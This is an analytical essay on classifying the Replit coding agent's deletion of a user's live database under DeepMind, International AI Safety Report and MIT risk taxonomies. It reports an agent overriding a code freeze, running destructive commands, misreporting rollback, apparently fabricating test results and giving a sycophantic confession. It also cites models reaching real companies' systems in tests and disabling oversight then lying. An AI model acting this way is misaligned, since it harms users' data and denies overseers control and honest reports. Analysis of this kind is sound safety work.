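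The same passage contains a principle called informed oversight. Overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed the output. Adapted to the Replit case, the principle suggests asking whether a careful person with only the agent's information would have approved the command, though Shah and colleagues do not propose this test.

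If that information included the freeze, the person would surely not have approved, whatever they believed about the database. If it included neither the freeze nor the rule about showing changes first, and the database looked like an empty test copy, a careful person might well have approved. Whether the deletion counts as misalignment or a mistake therefore depends mainly on whether Lemkin's instructions were in the text the model received when it issued the command.

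The agent may have had enough information to know that the command was forbidden but not that it would destroy data. In that case, the data loss would be a mistake under the short definition, because the agent did not know it would happen. Under the long definition, it would be misalignment, because the harm came from a tendency to override instructions, which no designer would endorse. The long definition should probably take priority, since Shah and colleagues call it the more precise one. But that classification depends heavily on the broad meaning of "know". In ordinary English, most people would say that the agent knowingly disobeyed and accidentally deleted the data.

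### Whose intent counts

Misalignment is harm against the intent of the developer, but Lemkin, the user, declared the freeze. He was developing an application, but "developer" in this definition means the developer of the AI system. At least three parties had intentions here, since Anthropic reportedly supplied the models, Replit built the agent and Lemkin used it.

Shah and colleagues do not explain what to do when one company makes the model and another builds the product. This hardly matters for the deletion itself, because none of the three wanted it. Replit sells an agent that is supposed to carry out its customers' instructions, and Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Anthropic had no apparent reason to want it either.

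The companies might still have had different intentions about the command. If Replit had instructed the agent to update the database automatically whenever the code changed, the model would have been following the product's developer when it broke the user's freeze. Calling the model misaligned for this would be odd, although Replit's product would clearly have had a serious design fault. Replit has not published the instructions it gave the agent, so outsiders cannot rule out that they included such an instruction.

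Shah and colleagues do suggest that developers could aim to train an AI system to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, and to pause or act conservatively if the user gives unexpectedly negative feedback. Lemkin had been complaining for at least a day before the deletion, so both suggestions would have applied. But these are DeepMind's suggestions, and they do not show what Anthropic or Replit trained the agent to do.

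The classification also depends on what counts as the AI system. If it is only the language model, software that drops part of a conversation is outside the system, and the resulting harm is a mistake. If it is Replit's whole agent, that software is part of the system, and the same fault starts to look like an intrinsic reason. Shah and colleagues seem to mean only the model, since they write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a specific input, while assessing mistakes requires examining the wider deployment. The labels below use that narrower meaning.

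### A label for each act

The table shows how the definitions apply to the acts in the fact sheet. Each confidence rating reflects both the evidence that the act happened and how clearly the definition fits it.

| Act | Label | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | Misalignment | Moderate | Lemkin had prohibited all changes. The label would be wrong if his instruction did not reach the model |
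| Destructive command on live data | Misalignment and mistake | Moderate that both apply | The command broke the freeze, but the damage also depended on a shared database that the agent may not have known about |
| Claim that rollback was impossible | Mistake | Moderate | The agent reportedly lacked the relevant documentation |
| Fabricated data and test results | Misalignment | Low | A model normally receives the real test results, but the details come only from Lemkin |
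| Explanation that it "panicked" | Misalignment, if it caused any harm | Low | The agent may have been agreeing with a user who had already accused it |
| Platform's choice to allow access | None of the four | High | People made this decision, and one change to the safety controls would have reversed its effect |

The misreporting needs its own labels because either it or the deletion could have been a mistake without the other being one. For example, the agent could have deleted the data by mistake and then made statements that contradicted information it had.

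"Mistake" is a better label than "misalignment" for the agent's claim about rollback. One example of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong, but if Masad was right about the missing documentation, the agent lacked the fact that would have corrected it. The missing documentation is a weaker excuse for the agent's further claim that it had destroyed every version of the database. A habit of stating guesses as facts is a trait of the model, possibly one that training encouraged because people tend to prefer confident answers, and under the broad definition it would be an intrinsic reason. Still, the second claim probably followed from the agent's false belief about rollback, so it doesn't change the label.

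The allegation that the agent reported false test results is, if true, a better candidate for misalignment than anything it did to the database. When a coding agent runs a test, it normally receives the result as text. If the text showed a failure and the agent reported a success, it misreported a result it had already received. Shah and colleagues describe a comparable hypothetical system, which writes tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts when human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Their system also has a long-term goal of getting its code deployed, and there is no sign of such a goal here. Confidence in this classification is low because Lemkin has not published the test results alongside the agent's reports. The agent may never have run the tests and simply invented a result, which designers would not endorse either, but which is a different fault from misreporting a result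 it had received.

The invented records are more ambiguous than the test results, since they may have been ordinary sample data that Lemkin had not forbidden.

The agent may have given its "panic" explanation because Lemkin's leading questions invited it. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, as a form of misalignment. They cite an experiment in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's evaluation matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. If the agent was likewise telling Lemkin what he seemed to expect, its confession was a small instance of misalignment, even if the deletion was an innocent mistake. But the confession probably harmed no one, and none of the four areas applies without harm.

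The event as a whole is best classified as a mixture of misalignment and mistake. Misuse and structural risk can be confidently ruled out. The agent's decision to run the command seems somewhat more likely than not to be misalignment, mainly because a general ban on changes should have stopped it whatever it believed about the database. Greater confidence would require the text the model received just before it acted. It would also require a clearer rule for classifying errors of judgement, which has to come from the taxonomy rather than from more evidence about Replit.

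Classifying the incident as "misalignment" would mean that something in the model or its training led it to override an instruction. It would not imply that the agent had a hostile plan, although a reader who sees only the label in an incident list might think so.

### Why DeepMind leaves mistakes aside

The choice of label matters in DeepMind's approach because Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from the rest of their paper. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well for AI. Defences that can withstand an adversary should also stop accidents, since a mistaken AI is not trying to get around them. Many people are already working to make AI systems more capable, which should also reduce mistakes.

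Google DeepMind recognises some exceptions. An AI doing scientific research could invent a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and military competition could push governments to use AI where a single error would be catastrophic. The company also accepts that mistakes will do more damage as AI systems converse less and act on the world more.

This is a reasonable way to set priorities for severe harm, and the Replit deletion does not refute it. But the argument depends on people continuing to apply the usual precautions to AI systems, and in this small case that did not happen. Replit had not kept development work away from live data, which is one of the most basic precautions in software. An incident classed as a mistake under this scheme is therefore not necessarily minor, because DeepMind's researchers set mistakes aside on the expectation that other people would have the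 precautions in place.

### Whether DeepMind has changed its definitions

Google's later safety documents have not replaced the April 2025 definitions or clarified the boundary between misalignment and mistakes. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* is its protocol for deciding when a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, contained an "exploratory approach" to misalignment that focused on detecting when a model's reasoning ability might enable it to undermine human control. That is a much narrower concern than harm for any intrinsic reason, and it would not cover a biased loan system.

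Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) combines misalignment with the risks of AI that can do AI research. It also extends the protocol beyond severe risks to some that are only "significant". A model reaches the lower threshold for misalignment when Google can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control because it understands its situation well enough and can get around basic oversight. The glossary has no entry for mistakes and no new test of what a model knows. For safeguards against misalignment, Google refers readers to the 2025 paper.

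The framework measures what models are capable of, so it would not provide a label for the Replit deletion in any case. An agent can run a database command that its user has banned without any special ability to undermine human control.

A May 2026 incident helps show how Google uses the word "misalignment" in practice. During a cybersecurity test, its Gemini model gained access to the protected systems of three real companies. Google said it did not consider this misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), published by Axios, reported that the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one and that the model was not supposed to have internet access. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two using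 login details it found in a public repository. It stopped when it determined that the companies were real.

Neither report gives Google's reasoning, but the decision is consistent with the funeral example. The model had permission to attack the targets in the exercise, and the harm arose because it did not know that some of them were real.

Anthropic took a different view of similar events involving its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three of these cases and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. In it, the company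 blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The two companies may have seen different behaviour. Gemini reportedly stopped when it realised its error, whereas a model engaged in motivated reasoning would discount evidence it already had. But the comparison shows that an incident is not necessarily a mistake just because the model had false information about its surroundings. Investigators still have to examine what the model did with that information.

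Google's decision about Gemini supports calling the Replit deletion a mistake to the extent that the damage came from a shared database that nobody had told the agent about. It gives much less support for calling the violation of the freeze a mistake, because Gemini's instructions allowed it to attack what it took to be its targets, whereas Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to change anything.

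## Classifying it under the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives a firmer result than DeepMind's scheme, partly because the report's main categories don't depend on what the agent knew. The deletion was a malfunction and belongs under reliability challenges rather than loss of control. The agent's false statements are harder to place because the report discusses false information under both headings.

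### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The glossary of the 2026 edition defines the three main categories roughly as follows:

- Malicious use: someone uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The chapters in this category cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunction: a system fails "to operate as intended by its developer or user", which leads to incorrect or harmful outputs or disrupts operations.
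- Systemic risks: AI changes how people behave, how organisations work or how society is structured, and the risk comes from those changes rather than directly from what AI can do. Effects on jobs are one example.

Malicious use does not apply, because nobody wanted the data deleted. The closest thing to a systemic risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. The International AI Safety Report discusses it as a risk to human autonomy. Lemkin later said that he should have challenged the agent's claim about rollback, but one customer's misplaced trust is not a systemic risk, because it does not change how organisations work. If businesses generally let agents work on live data, that might be a systemic risk, and the deletion would be one example of the resulting harm.

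The deletion was a malfunction whether the agent overrode the freeze, misread a failed query or never received Lemkin's instruction, because in each case it did not do what its user intended. The definition avoids two problems that arose with DeepMind's. It refers to what the developer or the user intended, so going against Lemkin's intention is enough, even if Replit had told the agent to update the database automatically. Bengio and colleagues also define an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, so a fault in the software around the model is still a fault in the system.

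### Reliability challenges and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report divides malfunctions between two chapters. The first covers reliability, defined as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". A malfunction is roughly a failure to function as intended, so almost any malfunction is a reliability failure unless there is a reason to classify it elsewhere. The chapter lists five kinds of failure: hallucination, basic reasoning failures, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and coordination failures between agents.

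Agents receive special attention because they act on other systems directly, so their failures may cause harm "with no opportunity for human intervention".

The second chapter covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues distinguish these scenarios from current cases of AI behaving in unintended or undesirable ways, for which they refer readers to the reliability chapter. They write that loss of control would require much greater capabilities, and that the system would have to use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. The cross-reference is the closest the 2026 edition comes to a rule for borderline cases, and it clearly supports classifying a July 2025 incident under reliability.

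### The deletion as a reliability failure

The deletion closely matches the report's description of agent failures, since Lemkin seems to have discovered the damage only afterwards. Of the report's five kinds of failure, a failure in using tools fits best. That group includes failures of short-term working memory, which would describe the deletion well if the agent had lost the freeze instruction during a long session.

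The list has no entry for an agent that disregards an instruction it has received. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, uses more specific labels. In one session about passwordless login, the agent repeatedly changed the settings of the service that stored the application's user accounts. The developer complained that this had destroyed existing user data and that the next change would have deleted the accounts again. The analysis labels the symptom a violation of the developer's constraints and the cause a failure to follow instructions. Both labels would fit the Replit deletion if the freeze instruction reached the model.

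That analysis describes its subject as "developer-agent misalignment" in its subtitle. People can therefore agree on the facts of an event and still classify it differently, as misalignment or as a reliability failure, depending on the terms they use.

### Whether anyone lost control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. By Lemkin's account, he told the agent to stop making changes and it carried on, so he had little ability to adjust its behaviour. But he could still halt it by closing the project or leaving Replit, and no published account describes the agent resisting. Even if he lost control for a time, regaining it was neither extremely costly nor impossible.

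In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the January 2025 edition's definition would not cover the deletion, "even using its broadest interpretation", because regaining control was simple. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Stix also belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition. Their assessment is the most direct application of the definition to this case, though it is not an official ruling.

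Lemkin's recovery of his data is less relevant to this classification than it may seem. Stix and colleagues judge how hard an event is to contain by how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions and to interrupt the harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again. Restoring the database was like standing the dominoes up again. If the rollback had failed, Lemkin's loss would have been much worse, but he would have had just as much control over the agent, and the deletion would still have been a reliability failure.

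Stix and colleagues call such an event a "Deviation", meaning that it causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. They set the upper limit for deviations at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Another of their deviations is a case in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find the cheapest option, and the agent bought something without consent.

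Other definitions of loss of control have a much lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent, so a literal reading would cover the deletion. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios detailed enough to estimate the economic impact, and none was as small as a deviation. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about future AI tend to choose dramatic ones. They also point out, more convincingly, that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which in EU usage must have a significant impact on the Union's market.

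*The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses a broader definition still. An agent loses control at time t if three conditions hold:

- The action it executes, a_t, is outside A_auth(s_t), the set of actions the operator has authorised in the current state s_t.
- The action changes something observable in the outside world, written Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅.
- No safeguard interrupts the change.

Deleting a database during a freeze meets all three conditions, provided that Lemkin counts as the operator and his instruction determined what was authorised. The definition is practical because investigators can apply it to records of what changed without relying on the agent's account. But it would make loss of control a fairly ordinary event. Someone who knew the term only from the International AI Safety Report would get a very wrong impression of what happened at Replit.

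### Why the misreporting also belongs under reliability

The agent's false statements seem at first to fit loss of control better than the deletion does. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that a misaligned system might "provide false information, conceal undesirable actions, or resist shutdown". The agent did provide false information, and SaaStr accused it of concealment.

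However, false information is also the first kind of failure in the reliability chapter. Bengio and colleagues define a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual, and do not require a particular cause. One of their examples is a system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Replit's agent made the opposite error when it denied that a real rollback feature existed.

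The loss-of-control chapter describes a misaligned system that gives false information so that it can keep pursuing a goal that conflicts with people's intentions. Nothing published about Replit's agent suggests such a goal. When Lemkin confronted the agent, it admitted the deletion and exaggerated the damage by telling him that his data was unrecoverable, which would not obviously have helped it to do anything. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about their actions when confronted.

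Even a denial would be weak evidence of a hidden goal. In one of the trials by Kaya and colleagues, an agent running a small Qwen model erased database 0 and then reported that the production database, which it identified as database 0, "was not affected". The trials do not show why the model wrote this denial, though it would look like a cover-up in a news story. Such denials were rare. Kaya and colleagues classed three reports as denying a change and 19 as missing one. In a typical miss, the agent reported that it had updated an order when it had created a new record.

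Proof that the Replit agent was misaligned would not be enough to classify the deletion as loss of control, because misalignment only makes loss of control more likely. The International AI Safety Report defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, so a single event can only be evidence of it. The report describes an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user as misaligned, but considers it unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows loss of control.

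Replit's logs might yet show that the agent invented test results to hide its failures. That would greatly strengthen the case for misalignment under DeepMind's scheme. The International AI Safety Report's scheme would treat it as a worrying sign of deception, but would still class the misreporting under reliability because Lemkin could still halt the agent. Because the label would stay the same, it conveys little about the cause. "Reliability challenges" covers both a chatbot that gives outdated information and an agent that overrides an explicit ban.

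### Criticality, access and permissions

According to the International AI Safety Report, loss of control could happen if an AI system had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. Agents in July 2025 lacked the capabilities. The report says they could not operate autonomously for long enough, partly because they lost track of their progress on longer tasks. That weakness may have contributed to the deletion, if the agent lost track of the freeze.

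The International AI Safety Report identifies three important features of the deployment environment, citing Stix and colleagues. Applying them to Replit's set-up gives mixed results.

Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with. Energy grids and financial systems are highly critical, but a new application's database of executives and companies is not. None of the published accounts mentions another system that depended on the database, so the failure probably could not have spread far.

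Access means the resources and channels an AI system can use to affect the world. Replit's agent could run commands, and it could reach live data because the database was shared. This was more access than it needed, since a test copy would have been enough for most development work.

Permissions are authorisations to take specific actions, such as executing code. Lemkin had withdrawn his permission for any change, but Replit's software still allowed the agent to make changes. The technical sense of permission, meaning what the software allowed, is more useful for explaining the outcome and matches how Leung and colleagues scored the case for control.

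Broad access and permissions therefore help explain how one command could destroy live data, and low criticality helps explain why the consequences were limited. These features affect how likely and how severe a loss of control would be, but they don't determine whether one has occurred. If an agent at a power company deleted a critical database in the same way, the harm could be far greater, but the deletion would still be a reliability failure as long as people could readily regain control of the agent.

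### A label for each act

The confidence ratings work in the same way as those for DeepMind's scheme.

| Act | Label | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | Reliability challenges | Moderate | The agent did not work as Lemkin intended, but the details come only from him |
| Destructive command on live data | Reliability challenges | High | Both sides agree that the agent deleted the data, and nobody intended it to |
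| Claim that rollback was impossible | Reliability challenges (hallucination) | High | The claim was false, and the agent presented it as fact |
| Fabricated data and test results | Reliability challenges (hallucination) | Moderate | The definition fits if the agent presented the material as real, but only Lemkin has described it |
| Explanation that it "panicked" | Reliability challenges (hallucination), if false | Low | Nobody has established whether the explanation has any truth in it |
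| Platform's choice to allow access | Neither heading | High | Replit's staff chose this design. It made harm more likely but was not a failure of the AI system |

### Whether the edition makes a difference

The January 2025 edition, which was current when the agent deleted the database, leads to the same label. It defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left some doubt about cases where regaining control would be possible but extremely difficult and costly. The 2026 edition repeats the phrase in its summary and glossary, but its chapter on loss of control explicitly includes cases where regaining control is extremely costly, which clarifies the category's lower boundary. The Replit deletion falls well below that boundary in either edition.

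Besides bias, the narrower 2026 edition leaves out environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Of these, only privacy appears connected to the case, because the database contained records of executives. But the published complaints are about deletion and fabrication, and none alleges that the agent disclosed the records.

The first edition was published before the incident. Neither of the two chapters on malfunctions in the 2026 edition mentions it, although the loss-of-control chapter cites the paper by Stix and colleagues, which mentions it.

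Two shorter updates came out between the editions. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in October 2025, covered advances in capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Because the 2026 edition is later, its definitions supersede any wording in the updates. No other key update appears to have come out by December 2026.

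The 2026 edition states that current AI systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. This assessment has become outdated faster than the edition's definitions. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), the report's chair said that AI agents had recently acted against instructions, escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection, and he called these agents "uncontrolled".

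Those events do not change the label for the Replit deletion, because there is no evidence that the agent escaped containment or tried to prevent anyone from stopping it. But the advice to treat current misbehaviour as a reliability problem depends on current systems being unable to do anything worse. For an incident in late 2026, it would be safer to check directly whether people could regain control and how difficult that would be.

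## Classifying it under the MIT AI Risk Repository

Only the MIT scheme has a published label for the deletion. The AI Incident Database entry lists the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional, the timing as post-deployment and the hazard as subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". A language model assigned all four labels. Classifying the event by hand gives much the same result for the destructive command, but different results for the agent's false statements and for Replit's decision to let the agent access live data. The published entry has no place to record those two classifications.

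### What the two taxonomies record

The Causal Taxonomy has three categories, each with three levels:

- Entity: a human or an AI system caused the risk through a decision or action. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction between the two rather than from either alone, and risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified.
- Intent: the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). "Other" is for descriptions that don't make this clear.
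- Timing: the risk occurs before or after deployment. "Other" covers risks that span both stages or have no stated time.

Slattery and colleagues adapted these categories from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways an AI system might become dangerous. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean the point when end users, not just developers, are using the product.

The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. The risks that most often did not fit were those in which the AI system itself breaks down or behaves badly, so the MIT team added a seventh domain for them, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". Four of the 24 subdomains could plausibly apply to the Replit case: 7.3 and 7.1 to the agent's actions, 3.1 to its false statements, and 5.1 to Lemkin's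 reliance on it.

### The rules for choosing

Slattery and colleagues labelled each risk as its author had presented it and tried not to infer intent. They chose "Other" when a risk fitted more than one level of a causal category, and the most relevant subdomain when it fitted several.

Under these rules, a risk with mixed causes gets the vague label "Other", while a risk with mixed hazards gets a specific label that leaves out some of those hazards. "Other" can mean either that a source describes two causes or that it doesn't identify any.

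The Replit deletion is difficult to classify by following the source's presentation because the sources disagree about whether the misreporting was intentional. According to one headline attached to the database entry, the tool "lies to cover its tracks", but Masad blamed the false rollback claim on missing documentation.

The hand labels below are based on the fact sheet rather than on any single report. Intent is labeled "Other" if the sources conflict about it or if only one party has described it.

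### How the published label was made

According to the AI Incident Database, the classifications come from a tool built by Simon Mylius. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool sends two requests to a version of Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model summarises the news reports, identifies the harms and assigns the MIT labels. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was, using only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

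The tool also stores a short justification for each choice and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information. The public entry for the Replit case shows neither, so readers cannot tell from that page why the model assigned 7.3.

The labelling model was probably closely related to the models that reportedly ran Replit's agent, and may have been one of them. The Stack named Claude Sonnet 4 as part of the agent, and in June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed the same model as the tracker's current classifier. There is no evidence that this affected the label. Rerunning the entry with another company's model would be an easy way to check for an effect.

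From spot-checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The estimate doesn't cover subdomains or causes, so the published accuracy figures don't directly show whether the Replit label is right. Mylius called the trends in the data "illustrative" until further study.

In a 2026 pilot study, the MIT team tested the causal and domain labels by having eight language models classify the ten incidents that two human reviewers had also classified. On the Causal Taxonomy, every model agreed with the reviewers' final consensus more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the reviewers' own rate of agreement did so by about one incident in ten, which the team did not consider meaningful in such a small sample.

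These results are encouraging, but the comparison is more lenient toward the models than it appears. Suppose two reviewers agree on seven incidents out of ten, then settle each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer. On average, a reviewer's original answers will match the consensus on 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on seven would equal the human baseline while doing worse than a typical reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model and each reviewer with a consensus that neither helped produce.

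The pilot also provides little evidence of how well the models distinguish between the subdomains of system failures, which is the distinction that matters most for Replit. The team picked one incident from each of the seven domains, plus an extra one from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten incidents came from the domain on system failures.

The label may also change, because the MIT team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. In the pilot, each model classified every incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, but even it sometimes classified the same reports differently.

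### Whether the AI was the cause

"AI" is the natural choice for entity if entity means whoever ran the command, because the agent ran it and Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The repository's database defines entity as the one the sources present as the main cause, and most of the coverage was about an AI that went rogue.

But the command caused the loss only in combination with Replit's decision to let development work and live data share a database. That decision would have been harmless if the agent had obeyed the freeze. Slattery and colleagues describe "Other" as this kind of combination in their 2026 paper.

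The AI Incident Database's own page defines "Other" slightly differently, as cases where the main entity is ambiguous or is neither a human nor an AI, and does not mention interaction between them. A classifier using that definition would have had less reason to choose "Other" for the Replit deletion. The page seems to follow an earlier version of the taxonomy, since it lists 23 subdomains and the 2026 paper lists 24.

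The tool hardly ever chooses "Other". The database page counts 699 incidents caused by AI, 281 caused by humans and only 8 labelled "Other", or less than 1%. In the MIT team's own labelling of published risks, "Other" made up about 20%. Part of the gap is probably real, because news stories usually identify a culprit and abstract lists of risks often don't. The model may also be biased toward definite answers, and the counts alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

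A good objection to using "Other" more freely is that some human decision contributes to every incident, since people design every AI system and decide what it can reach. If any such contribution were enough, "AI" would never apply. One reasonable limit is to count a human decision as a separate cause only when it departs from ordinary good practice. Replit's decision to share a database between development and production counts as a separate cause under this limit, because keeping development away from live data is a basic precaution.

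The event is much easier to classify when it is split into separate acts. The agent's command gets the label "AI", and the platform's choice, which people made, gets "Human". If the whole event must have one label, "Other" fits better than "AI" under the 2026 definition. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from both.

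### Whether it was unintentional

Under the MIT definition, intent depends on whether whoever was pursuing the goal expected the outcome, not on malice or on whether anyone had prohibited the action. The deletion and the breach of the freeze can therefore have different labels, even if a single command caused both.

The data loss was almost certainly unintentional in this sense. The agent appeared to be trying to get an application working, and destroying the application's records would not help. No source suggests that the agent, Replit or Lemkin expected the records to disappear. The agent's own explanation is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence.

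The changes during the freeze are harder to label. The edits themselves were expected outcomes, because an agent that edits a program expects it to change. Whether the agent also expected to break a rule depends on whether the text the model received included Lemkin's instruction. If it did, the breach looks intentional under the definition, even without any wish to do harm. If the instruction had dropped out of a long conversation, the agent would not have expected the breach.

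Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether the breach was intentional, and labellers aren't supposed to guess under the MIT rules, so "Other" is the right label for it. The published entry has a single intent label for the whole incident, and "unintentional" is a fair choice if the entry is mainly about the lost data.

The timing of all the agent's acts is "Post-deployment", because Replit had released the agent and Lemkin was a paying customer. His own application may have been unfinished, but the category refers to the deployment of the AI system, not of what a customer builds with it.

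### A failure of capability or a goal of its own

The hardest choice in the Domain Taxonomy is between 7.3 and 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The short description of 7.1 covers AI systems that act in conflict with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". By that description alone, the deletion belongs under 7.1, because Lemkin was a user who wanted nothing to change and the agent deleted the database.

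However, nearly every failure conflicts with a user's goals, so if that conflict were sufficient, almost nothing would be left in 7.3. For example, a navigation app that sends a driver to the wrong town also acts against its user's goal.

The title of 7.1 also includes the condition that the AI is pursuing its own goals. The longer description in the supplement to the MIT paper is even narrower. It is about systems that might rival or surpass human intelligence, resist being shut down, hide their objectives while people are watching, and gather money or other resources. No one has reported Replit's agent doing any of these things.

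A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the short description lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as ways developers might introduce misaligned behaviour, and neither requires a very advanced system. Training may have taught the model to get an application working regardless of the user's limits. If so, it had a goal, in a weak sense, that conflicted with Lemkin's. The same possibility made misalignment somewhat more likely than not under DeepMind's definitions.

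It carries less weight here because DeepMind's definition covers any harmful tendency in the model, including a bias or a false belief, while 7.1 requires a goal. The MIT rules also discourage labellers from filling gaps with their own theories. Nobody has published evidence about the model's training or reasoning, so headlines about an agent "going rogue", which present it as having a will of its own, are a weak basis for a label.

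The case for 7.3 is that it fits under almost any explanation of what went wrong. Its longer description covers "the failure of an AI system to fulfill its intended purpose" and identifies four situations in which this happens:

- The system lacks a skill or has only a poor version of it. This would fit if the agent misread a failed query as an empty database, or lost track of an instruction during a long session.
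- The system meets conditions that its training did not anticipate. A live database attached to development work might be one, although nothing is known about what the training covered.
- Unusual or corrupted input disrupts the system. There is no evidence of this at Replit.
- The designers made an oversight or left a bug. Slattery and colleagues give a lack of comprehensive technical safeguards as a common example, and Replit's failure to separate the databases is among the best-documented facts in the case.

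The main objection to 7.3 is its title, "Lack of capability or robustness". "Lack of capability" is an odd description of an agent that could build a prototype in hours and quote the freeze instruction back to Lemkin afterwards. If the agent had the instruction when it ran the command, it could read it but could not follow such instructions every time, and "robustness" has to be read a little broadly to cover that.

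On the present evidence, 7.3 is still the better label. It requires no assumption about the agent's goals, and it is correct even if the instruction never reached the model. 7.1 would be better if a log showed that the model had the instruction, recognised that it applied, and went ahead anyway to finish the task.

The tool's agreement adds only a little support. The database page shows 261 incidents in the system failures domain, 253 of them labeled 7.3. The remaining subdomains, which include misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and lack of transparency, account for the other eight. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* likewise reports that the overwhelming majority of incidents in the domain fall under 7.3. Once the tool had classified the Replit deletion as a system failure, it was almost certain to label it 7.3.

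The tool's frequent use of 7.3 may be correct, since most AI failures so far may have been failures of capability. But the subdomain is very broad. The AI Incident Database gives the same label to an experiment in which an AI ran an office vending machine and lost hundreds of dollars.

### The false statements and the user's trust

The agent's claim about rollback fits subdomain 3.1, "false or misleading information", better than it fits 7.3. Subdomain 3.1 covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", which can lead people to hold false beliefs and suffer material harm when they act on them. If Lemkin had accepted the claim and rebuilt the application from scratch, he would have lost data that Replit's software could restore. Slattery and colleagues list an outdated store of knowledge as one cause, and missing documentation is a close equivalent.

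The word "inadvertently" in 3.1 matters more for the fabricated test results. If the agent invented them because it had never run the tests, 3.1 still fits. If it received a failing result and reported a pass to appear successful, the error was hardly inadvertent, and the reference to deception under 7.1 would fit better. DeepMind's scheme has the same difficulty with the test results, and the same missing records would resolve both. Until those records are published, 3.1 is the safer label because it doesn't require explaining the agent's motive.

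The agent's claim to have "panicked" also belongs under 3.1 if it was false. Another listed cause is training that encourages a model to agree with its user, and Lemkin's questions contained many suggestions the agent could agree with.

Subdomain 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", applies when users trust an AI system beyond its capabilities, for example by letting it act in risky situations that it is poorly equipped to handle. Lemkin kept relying on the agent after he had caught it inventing data.

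Two facts count against making 5.1 the main label. Lemkin did not trust the agent blindly, since he ordered it to stop making changes and complained when it carried on. He also did not know that it was working on live data, and he can hardly be blamed for misjudging a risk that the product concealed from him.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another deletion, in which Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands while Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to a new server. The monitor's machine-written summary attributes the deletion to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", and mentions the lack of manual review and of validated backups. If that is accurate, 5.1 is a serious candidate for Grigorev's case. Lemkin, by contrast, had demanded manual review, and Replit's agent went ahead without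 it.

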